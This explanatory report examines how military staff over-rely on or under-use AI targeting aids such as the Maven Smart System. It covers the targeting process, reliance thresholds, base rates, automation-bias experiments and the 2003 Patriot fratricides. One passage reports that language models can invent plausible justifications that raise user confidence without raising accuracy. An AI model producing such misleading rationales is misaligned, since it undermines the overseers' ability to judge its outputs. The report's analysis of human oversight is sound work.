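# Misuse, disuse and abuse of AI decision aids in military operations

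## What military decision aids do and how people misuse them

A military decision aid, often called a decision-support system, is a computer system that gives a person information, a recommendation or a ranking and leaves the decision to that person. Current aids use artificial intelligence (AI) to find vehicles in drone video, sort intelligence reports, propose targets and rank the weapons that could hit them. An officer then accepts, changes or rejects the output.

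Because people decide how to act on a decision aid's output, an aid can contribute to harm even when it works as intended, and a good one can be wasted. Staff may follow a wrong recommendation or ignore a right one. A headquarters may install the software but leave too few people to check its output. Someone may also use the system for an unapproved purpose.

Most of these problems are older than AI. *Trust in automation*, a research review by Lee and See, describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The review also mentions paper-mill operators who made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

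### From sensor to strike

Two manuals from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff describe in detail the process these systems fit into. *JP 3-60* (2018) lays out the targeting cycle that all the services share, and *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets rules for the intelligence behind each target. Both editions are older than the software now in use, but the order of decisions still broadly matches Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, an account from the 2026 Iran war of how US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, plans its strikes. An invented case can illustrate that order. In it, an enemy may be using a warehouse to store missiles.

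A drone films long vehicles outside a warehouse. A computer-vision model, software trained to recognise objects in images, labels one of them a missile transporter. The analyst sees a yellow box around the object in the live feed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The analyst then decides whether the label is right.

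If the analyst accepts it, the staff nominates the warehouse as a possible target and opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages for the intelligence, planning and legal material. In an Army headquarters, a targeting officer does much of this work, according to the U.S. Army's *FM 3-60* (2023). Basic facts about the building go into a military intelligence database. Under the 2016 standards, many users could propose a new record or a change, but only accounts with a "responsible producer" code could alter the controlled part of the database. The account holder sees the proposed entry and decides whether it counts as finished intelligence. The rule protects the database from careless edits, but it also means a planner who notices an out-of-date record has to ask someone else to correct it.

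The next check is target vetting, which commanders can skip. Intelligence agencies examine whether the warehouse is what the folder describes. *JP 3-60* reserves vetting for targets that carry a high risk of mistaken identity or may also have a civilian use, and warns that vetting every target would overload the agencies. Commanders do not have to accept the agencies' conclusion. In the next step, validation, a board decides whether the target fits the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. If it does, the warehouse goes on a target list, with or without restrictions. The staff also keeps a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools, but it can protect a building only if someone has listed it.

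The staff then needs a weapon. A specialist called a weaponeer matches munitions to the building and normally offers several options in order of effectiveness, each with an estimate of the likely harm to civilians and their property. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. In the software, a user can select the target on a map and compare nearby aircraft and other forces by time to strike, distance and fuel, while an algorithm proposes and ranks the candidates.

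The commander receives much less information than the folder contains. Targeting staff condense each folder into a brief, planners build a recommended plan from the briefs, and the joint force commander normally hears a summary of that plan. The commander then formally approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets, in which the warehouse is one line.

Tasking orders then go to the units, which plan the mission in detail. Before anyone fires, *JP 3-60* calls for rechecking whether the target is where the plan puts it and still matters to the operation. After the strike, analysts assess the damage. Targets that appear at short notice go through a faster version of these steps, and where one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the manual describes "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

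Half a dozen or more people process the warehouse as a target before it is bombed. Only the analyst who accepts the label, the producer who accepts the record, and any vetting agencies that are consulted try to establish whether it holds missiles. The weaponeer, the lawyer and the commander rely largely on what those people wrote, so several people can approve an early mistake without anyone checking it again.

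### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the main current example of a decision aid, and US forces use it across much of this process. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first to help analysts review drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. Aalok Mehta of CSIS described the system to Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay" on other sources of data.

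CENTCOM's version of Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024, and people in industry told CSIS that the number has since grown a lot. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence, documents and the positions of friendly forces. Before Maven, staff carried detections by hand between "eight or nine systems", according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports a looser count of "six, eight, ten". Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that people used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it. Putting everything on one map is a real gain, but each transfer by hand also gave a second person a chance to notice something odd. It is hard to know how many errors people caught that way.

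Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later. They let a user question the system in ordinary English, work with uploaded documents, and look for patterns across thousands of detections over time. Accounts differ on how close they come to the targeting decision. Defense One treats the language model as a sophisticated interface that coordinates other modules and does not itself recommend targets. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. If Batir is right, the models help produce recommendations too, and a staff can trust a proposed course of action too much, just as it can a target label.

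The model inside Maven has also changed. Anthropic's Claude did this work until a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over contract limits on its use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that Maven had switched "months ago", and that he described its users' reactions to ChatGPT and Grok. Staff who had learned where Claude tends to go wrong now have to learn the weaknesses of other models.

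Maven's users include the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, intelligence agencies and NATO allies. They reportedly numbered more than 20,000 in May 2025. A senior official put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised personnel their own accounts (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The same article gives the ceiling of Palantir's contract as nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Many of the new users will never propose a target, since Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The office in charge of the system, long the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, is now called the Super Intelligence Office, which matters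 when searching for official documents (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

The case for Maven rests mostly on speed. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the evidence it presents is about speed and headcount, not rigor or judgment. A smaller cell also has fewer people to notice a mistake. European forces face similar pressures, and *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, examines the frictions that compressed decisions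 and automation create.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard terms for what goes wrong with decision aids come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 the researchers Parasuraman and Riley divided how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse.

"Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" defines *use* as operators voluntarily turning automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which can lead operators to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms are a common cause. *Abuse* occurs when designers automate functions and managers introduce the automation "without due regard for the consequences for human performance", leaving operators with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

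Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. If a headquarters gives one analyst 300 alerts a shift, the analyst may start accepting them all without checking (misuse) or stop looking at them (disuse). An investigator who examines only the analyst's conduct will miss the cause, which is the workload the headquarters set.

Neither "misuse" nor "abuse" implies bad intent here, although both suggest it in everyday English. Lee and See reserve "misuse" for cases where people "inadvertently" rely on automation in conditions it was not built for. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) likewise traces misuse and disuse to honest mistakes, such as failing to recognise that a manual alternative is available or misjudging how useful each option is. In this sense, an officer who trusts a system's wrong label in good faith has misused the system, and a general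 who rushes it into service out of sincere enthusiasm may have abused it. The terms include no separate category for someone who knowingly uses a system for a forbidden purpose.

Plainer names avoid the confusion, with a fourth for the person who does mean it. The examples are invented.

| Name | Term in Parasuraman and Riley | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Misuse | Following or trusting a decision aid more than its accuracy in that situation warrants | An analyst accepts a label on a blurred image because the model did well on sharp ones |
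| Under-use | Disuse | Rejecting or ignoring a decision aid when relying on it would give better results | A watch officer mutes the missile alerts after a week of false ones and misses a real launch |
| Organisational abuse | Abuse | Designing or deploying automation without due regard for what it does to the performance of the people who work with it | A headquarters doubles the number of targets it wants each day and keeps the same two reviewers |
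| Deliberate misuse | None | Knowingly using a decision aid outside its approved purpose, or using its output as cover for a decision made on other grounds | A commander who has already chosen to hit the warehouse has the query rerun until the software supports the choice |

*Automation bias* is an individual reviewer's tendency to let an automated recommendation replace their own search for and weighing of evidence. For example, an analyst might skip a second camera view of the warehouse because the yellow box already has a label. The tendency can persist "even in the face of contradictory evidence" (Kahn, 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*).

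Relying too much on a decision aid leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. For example, staff bomb a warehouse that the system identified as a missile store, but it held farm machinery. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to notice or act on something because the system did not flag it. For example, nobody looks at a real launcher in the next street because the system did not draw a box around it.

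*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the algorithm is known to be accurate. An intelligence chief shows it by dismissing a model's warnings as "just the computer" after seeing the model beat the section's own analysts in tests. It is one of several causes of under-use. The watch officer who muted the alerts was tired of false alarms, not averse to algorithms.

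The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the output when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. Kahn gives an example from US aircraft carriers. During a catapult launch, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle for a safe take-off and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. The flight manual still tells them to watch the launch closely.

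### Why human approval does not by itself prevent error

Commanders often answer worries about AI by saying that a human gives final approval. On 11 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools against Iran and stressed that humans always make the final decision to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Human approval helps to settle who is responsible, but not how often that person is right. Kahn argues that faith in a "human-in-the-loop" creates a false sense of security.

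Suppose a system proposes *N* targets, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones. The number of wrong targets that get through is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*). If 5 percent of 1,000 proposals are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors lets 10 through, while one who catches 10 percent lets 45 through. Both cases satisfy a requirement that a human approve every target, but *c* depends on the conditions in which the reviewer works.

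Reviewers who are short of time may accept a decision aid's output without checking it fully. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through by the campaign group Airwars, describes an analyst who has three minutes to review the evidence that a man belongs to an enemy force. The analyst reads some of it, skips the rest and confirms the computer's rating. The story isn't evidence of how often this happens in a real headquarters, but it is plausible, and more so if a faster system produces more proposals and the number of reviewers doesn't grow with them.

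A reviewer who checks a recommendation against the database record that produced it will find that the two agree. An outdated record, like the one Defense One describes behind the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, can look as sound on the screen as a current one. Requiring more people to sign off makes little difference if they all read the same record, but a recent photograph or a call to a different agency might help.

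Human approval does not catch errors of omission, because the reviewer decides only on what the system has proposed. If the system misses a launcher in the next street, that launcher does not appear in the review queue.

Approving a target can also involve little judgement. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports, based on conversations with company representatives, that elements of Palantir's software can be automated enough that the operator approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. A human still decides, in the sense Admiral Cooper meant, but the decision is only as good as the evidence the soldier can see on that screen and has time to read.

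Human review is still useful, because a reviewer with an independent source and the authority to refuse can catch mistakes that the software cannot. But more human control is not always safer, as the F/A-18 pilots show, and US policy accordingly calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than direct human control of every function. The appropriate level depends on how accurate the system is at the particular task, which a commander has to find out before relying on it.

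## Deciding how much reliance a system deserves

A person has over-relied on a system if relying on it less would have been the better choice. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) judge reliance by comparing it with that of a rational decision-maker, who relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses and ignores it otherwise.

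The test has to use the expected result, given what the staff could have known at the time, because nobody knows the actual result in advance. An officer who strikes on a recommendation with a 60 percent chance of being right may have over-relied on it, even if the building turns out to hold missiles, while one who strikes on a recommendation with a 99 percent chance may have acted reasonably and still hit the wrong building. The test also depends on how well the staff would do without the aid. A system that is right 70 percent of the time deserves little reliance if analysts with the same images are right 85 percent of the time, and much more if they are right only 50 percent of the time.

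### The acceptance rule

Suppose a system recommends striking a building, and the recommendation has a probability *p* of being right. If the commander strikes and it is wrong, the cost is *C_false*, which includes any civilians killed. If the commander holds back and it was right, the cost is *C_miss*, such as the damage the missiles inside go on to do. Striking therefore has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C_false*, and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *C_miss*. Striking is the better choice only when the first is smaller, which rearranges to:

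*p* > *C_false* / (*C_false* + *C_miss*)

The threshold for *p* depends only on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If they are equally bad, *p* must exceed 50 percent. If a wrong strike is five times worse than a missed target, *p* must exceed about 83 percent. The threshold rises to about 95 percent if a wrong strike is 20 times worse, and to about 99 percent if it is 100 times worse.

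If each of the 13,000 strikes in the Iran war had rested on a recommendation that only just met the 95 percent threshold, about 620 would have been wrong. A commander who finds that number intolerable should conclude that a ratio of 20 is too low. Meeting the threshold also doesn't make a strike lawful, so validation and legal review still apply.

The threshold also depends on what the staff mean to do with the recommendation. Pointing a second camera at a building takes only a few minutes, and if a needless look does a fiftieth as much harm as a missed target, the threshold is only about 2 percent. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes an early raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. More than half of the software's detections in that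 period were wrong, which made them poor grounds for firing, but they were still worth a second look.

Checking before a strike is often the best choice. Suppose a check always gives the right answer but takes so long that one real target in ten escapes. The expected loss from checking is 0.1 × *p* × *C_miss*, where *p* is the probability that the target is real and *C_miss* is the loss from missing a real target. If a wrong strike is 20 times worse than a miss, checking is better than striking at once unless *p* is above 99.5 percent.

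### Why headline accuracy misleads

The *p* in the rule is the chance that a particular flag is right, which can be far lower than the accuracy a manufacturer advertises. Suppose a system examines 10,000 buildings in a city, and 100 of them are military. It flags 90 of the military buildings (90 percent) and 495 of the other 9,900 (5 percent). The staff receive 585 flags, and only about 15 percent of them are right.

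This system classified 9,495 of the 10,000 buildings correctly, so the manufacturer could truthfully call it 95 percent accurate. But a program that never flagged any building would be 99 percent accurate.

Most of the flags are wrong because the *base rate*, the share of examined buildings that are military, is only 1 percent. In a garrison district where half of 10,000 buildings are military, the same software would produce 4,500 right flags and 250 wrong ones. Nearly 95 percent of its flags would then be right, which is still just short of the threshold for a ratio of 20. A test in which half the images contain a tank is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a flag in a town with hardly any tanks.

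In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson described a real case of this reasoning. People involved in US planning for the Pacific had told her that less precise algorithms might be acceptable in a declared zone of sea, once commercial ships and small civilian boats have had time to leave. Most of the remaining vessels would be hostile, which raises *p*, and there would be fewer civilians to hit, which lowers *C_false*, but neither condition holds in a city.

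The 585 flags are still useful for deciding where to look, because they cover only 6 percent of the buildings but include 90 percent of the military ones.

### What a second check adds

Suppose we add a reviewer with separate evidence, such as a different sensor, who passes 90 percent of the correct flags and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Suppose also that any later reviewer does equally well with yet another source. The table's last column counts a missed military building as 1 and a strike on a civilian building as 20.

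| Checks before striking | Military buildings struck | Civilian buildings struck | Share of strikes that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 15% | 9,910 |
| One | 81 | 50 | 62% | 1,009 |
| Two | 73 | 5 | 94% | 126 |
| Three | 66 | 0.5 | 99% | 44 |
| No strikes at all | 0 | 0 | – | 100 |

The first check removes nine-tenths of the wrong strikes, but the result is still ten times worse than striking nothing. The system does more good than harm only after a third check. Each reviewer also rejects some real targets. After three checks, the force has missed 34 of the 100 military buildings, including ten that the system never flagged.

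These gains depend on the reviewers making unrelated mistakes. If 100 of the 495 wrong flags come from an out-of-date database that every reviewer consults, all 100 pass every check. After one check, 37 percent of the remaining flags are right. After three, only about 40 percent are, because each check passes those 100 wrong flags again and rejects some real targets.

The school in Minab shows how a record can become outdated. It stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). In a calculation like the one above, reviewers who all rely on such a record should count as one reviewer.

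Reviewers can also lose their independence if they see the system's answer before forming their own, and experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that this order matters. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports that people typically rely on a good aid less than would be optimal.

The best setting for the software alone may not suit the people who work with it. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods of how readily an automated monitor should raise an alarm. The setting that gave the monitor its best score did not give the best score for the monitor and its operator together. A headquarters should therefore choose the alert setting by testing the software and its operators together.

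### Whether the numbers still apply

A value of *p* measured last year in another country may be wrong today. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders to ask about a decision aid's scope, its data, and how people and the machine work together before they use it.

The question of scope is whether the system is doing the job its developers tested it for, in similar conditions. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), whose CSET report *AI for Military Decision-Making* sets out these questions, warn that deep learning systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. In their example, a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Operators can sometimes see that performance has dropped, but not always.

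Software may report high confidence even when it is usually wrong. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program that first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right about 25 percent of the time on the second sensor's data, but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". Under the acceptance rule, a *p* of 90 percent justifies a strike if a wrong strike is up to nine times as bad as a miss. A *p* of 25 percent justifies it only if a wrong strike is less than a third as bad as a miss, which is hard to imagine where civilians live.

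Probasco and colleagues also separate predictions based on physics from predictions about people. Software can calculate where a ballistic missile will land because the laws of motion are well understood and the data apply directly. Weather also follows known laws, and forecasters measure it constantly, but their forecasts are reliable only for about a week. An enemy commander's next move follows no such laws, and the commander may be trying to deceive observers. Relevant historical examples are also scarce, since a model might have millions of social media posts to learn from but at most a few hundred uprisings.

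Judging how much to rely on a system is worth attempting, but it calls for caution. The US Army War College article *Raven Sentry* describes an algorithm built to predict where attacks would occur in Afghanistan. Such forecasts are frequent enough for a staff to compare them with what happened and calculate a success rate, though that rate could fall as soon as the enemy changed its habits. There is no comparable record for forecasts of how a government would respond to an invasion.

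Large language models make scope harder to define, because a chatbot will attempt almost any task. A tool that summarises reports may be safe for a trained intelligence officer but unsafe for a senior commander who lacks the background to spot what it left out. A model may also invent a justification that fits what the user expects, which raises the user's confidence without raising *p*. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

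A commander should ask how the developers collected the system's data, how often it is updated and what is missing. One sensor can flood the system with reports from a single area, while an enemy who hides well hardly appears in the data. The commander should also ask how well the operators and the software perform together, and whether the headquarters has cut staff assuming the software would replace them.

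The report recommends that commanders authorise a decision aid for a particular time, place and context, and withdraw it when conditions change. It compares this with the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a short-range gun that defends ships. The gun can fire by itself, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions. This practice fits the acceptance rule. When a missile is seconds away and nothing friendly is nearby, a low *p* is enough to justify firing, because failing to fire could lose the ship and a false alarm would only waste ammunition. If a friendly aircraft is in the area, *p* must be higher because a false alarm could shoot it down.

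### Published accuracy figures for Maven

The public figures for Maven are old and cover different places and tasks. Defense One (2017) reported on a trial in the Middle East with video from a small ScanEagle drone. After a few days, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time. Just over a week into the trial, after several updates, accuracy had risen to around 80 percent. Maven also went to troops in Somalia that month, where more than half of its early detections were wrong.

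*Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that some models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts.

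None of these numbers gives a commander *p*. They don't separate false flags from misses or include the base rate. They also measure whether the software named an object correctly, not whether the object is a lawful target. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026). The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, but Maven's detection of a vehicle would count as correct either way.

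No newer accuracy figure appears to be public. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has "improved dramatically" since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, which is likely given how fast AI has advanced, but CSIS gives no figure. Performance can change within days. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the models were not adapted to snow or tanks, and Bateman and Manson say US staff had companies retrain them overnight.

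Recent figures mostly describe volume. Manson, in GZERO Media (2026), says the system went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it had language models, and that the ability to cross-check is eroding. The Pentagon may not have better numbers of its own. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor company-owned systems, and report that it has sharply cut back central testing of major weapons systems.

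### When nobody knows the costs or the odds

Many officers will object that nobody in a war has these numbers. Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist, wrote that most intelligence reports are uncertain. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, also contrasts AI planning tools with what he calls forgotten lessons on the nature of war.

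The objection is partly right, but commanders who refuse to estimate the costs still act as if they had. A commander who strikes on flags that are right 62 percent of the time is treating a wrong strike as at most 1.6 times as bad as a missed target. Few commanders would defend that ratio for a strike on a residential street. Calculating the ratio gives a lawyer or a superior a specific figure to challenge.

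Rough estimates are often enough. Suppose a staff believes that *p* is between 15 and 60 percent, and that a wrong strike is five to 100 times worse than a miss. The threshold is then between 83 and 99 percent. Since *p* is below the threshold in every case, the staff should not strike on the flag alone. If the ranges for *p* and the threshold overlap, the staff has good reason to check further.

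A staff can also estimate *p* by having analysts with independent evidence check a random sample of flags. If 30 of 200 are right, the true share is probably between 10 and 20 percent. Showing that a system meets a 95 percent threshold, at the usual level of statistical confidence, takes at least 62 correct flags in a row. Either result holds only for similar terrain, sensors and enemy behaviour, and is worthless if the analysts rely on the database that produced the flags.

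Sampling doesn't help with a one-off event. Probasco and colleagues compare the problem to tossing a coin, where thousands of tosses can establish that the odds are even but not how the next one will land. For a question such as whether an enemy general will surrender, there may not even be similar cases to count. A staff can still use the software's answer as an idea to test against other intelligence, but the acceptance rule should give no weight to a percentage attached to it.

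The cost ratio is a moral and political judgement that no amount of data can settle. It is the number of missed launchers that would justify the risk of hitting one occupied house, and it changes if the launcher is about to fire on a city. Commanders should set the ratio before an operation begins, while they are not yet under pressure to approve a particular target.

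## Recognising over-reliance

While a decision aid is right, an analyst who accepts every recommendation unchecked will make the same decisions as one who checks them all. Their decisions differ only when the aid is wrong, and by then a mistaken strike may already have killed people. To recognise over-reliance earlier, a supervisor has to look at how staff reach their decisions as well as how those decisions turn out.

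### How over-reliance develops

Over-reliance often begins as a sensible division of labour. An analyst with two video feeds, a radio and a chat window lets the software monitor the second feed, since it draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a launcher. After a while, nobody is really watching that feed. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that users become less vigilant about the task itself as well as about the machine.

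Next, the analyst relies on the recommendation instead of searching for evidence, and stops opening the second camera view. An analyst who does open it may still discount what it shows or look at it without taking it in, so a record of someone opening an image is weak evidence that they checked it.

Sharing a task also seems to weaken people's sense of responsibility for it. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports an explanation from the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues. People put less effort into shared tasks, just as they clap and cheer less loudly in a group, and a computer can count as another member of the group. Some people also treat the computer as an authority that knows more than they do. In a headquarters, people also share tasks with human colleagues, so an analyst may assume that a lawyer will catch a bad label, while the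 lawyer assumes that the analyst already has.

Users become less suspicious of an aid the longer it performs accurately. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's review of research from medicine and human factors, links errors of over-reliance to consistently accurate aids. Each check that finds nothing wrong makes the next one feel like a waste of time, and someone who has never seen the aid fail doesn't know what a failure looks like.

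Checking less as an aid improves is reasonable up to a point, but it can cancel the improvement. In the earlier case, 5 percent of 1,000 proposals were wrong, and reviewers who caught 80 percent of the errors let 10 through. If a new version of the software gets only 1 percent wrong, but the reviewers have come to trust it and now catch only 10 percent of the errors, nine wrong targets get through. That is almost as many as before, even though the software makes a fifth as many mistakes.

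An experiment with 27 radiologists shows how large the effect can be among professionals. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked them to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the effect.

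Researchers disagree about how much a heavy workload contributes to over-reliance. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several things at once, and at the end of a shift. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected how often people missed errors, so they may be just as likely to miss them on a quiet shift.

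### The 1999 flight-simulator experiment

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick of NASA wanted to know whether automation makes people less vigilant, or whether they would miss the same events without it. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response.

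The researchers told the aided group that the aid could miss events or report them wrongly, but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for six others. The table gives the average results per person.

| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 without a prompt | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
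| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Both kinds of error were common. All but one person in the aided group followed at least one of the six wrong instructions, and 23 percent followed all six. They could have caught each wrong instruction by glancing at an instrument they knew was always accurate.

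The aided group still did better overall, so a student who wanted the most correct responses was right to want the aid. Compared with the unaided group, its users gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the other 12. But if a mistake on one of those 12 is more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on an ordinary event, the unaided group did better. In targeting, where an aid's error can mean a strike on a school, the ratio could be far higher.

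The aid was 94 percent reliable, but the students estimated its reliability at about 82 percent on average. They still relied on it too much, so a survey that asks staff how far they trust a system may not reveal over-reliance.

The participants were students earning course credit, they had two five-minute practice runs, and no lives were at stake. But airline pilots made a similar mistake in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today reports that researchers reminded pilots of five other signs of an engine fire and then showed them a false fire warning during a simulated flight. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, although the same pilots answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

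### Advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to targeting. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy combatants or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, decided whether it showed a combatant or a civilian, and chose whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The robot disagreed at random.

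When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases. A summary from the University of California, Merced, put the share at about two-thirds and reported that accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. In the second, people trusted the most human-like robot only modestly more than the least human-like one. Making a decision aid look less human is therefore unlikely to prevent over-reliance.

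This experiment is weaker evidence of over-reliance than Skitka's. Her students had a perfect instrument in front of them, while these participants had only the memory of a brief image and didn't know that the advice was random. Someone who is unsure what they saw and believes the robot saw it better has some reason to change their answer. The experiment is most relevant to cases where a real targeting cell can't replay the video or doesn't take the time to.

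*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, suggests the opposite. Participants who got advice from a robot often questioned its moral understanding, and none described following the advice blindly. The two results are compatible, because people may doubt a machine's moral understanding and still accept its identification of a vehicle. The study also relied on participants' written accounts of their reasoning, and the airline pilots' answers show that what people say can differ widely from what they do.

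### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. It can fire by itself or leave the decision to its crew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. As it descended, the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, based on its flight path and the lack of a reply to an electronic identification request. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed.

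The crew therefore saw what appeared to be a missile heading for their own position. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no full picture of the air traffic around them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

The British inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, criticised the software and the crew's training as well as that decision. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and should have been much narrower, to match what Iraq was known to have. The training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

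The second was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot unit shot down near Karbala on 2 April after mistaking it for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the Army had responded to the first accident by having crews keep their launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired. In that account, a person took the last step before launch without realising that it amounted to permission to shoot.

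Between the two accidents, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and damaged it. Nobody was hurt.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. Those procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine correct warnings, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong.

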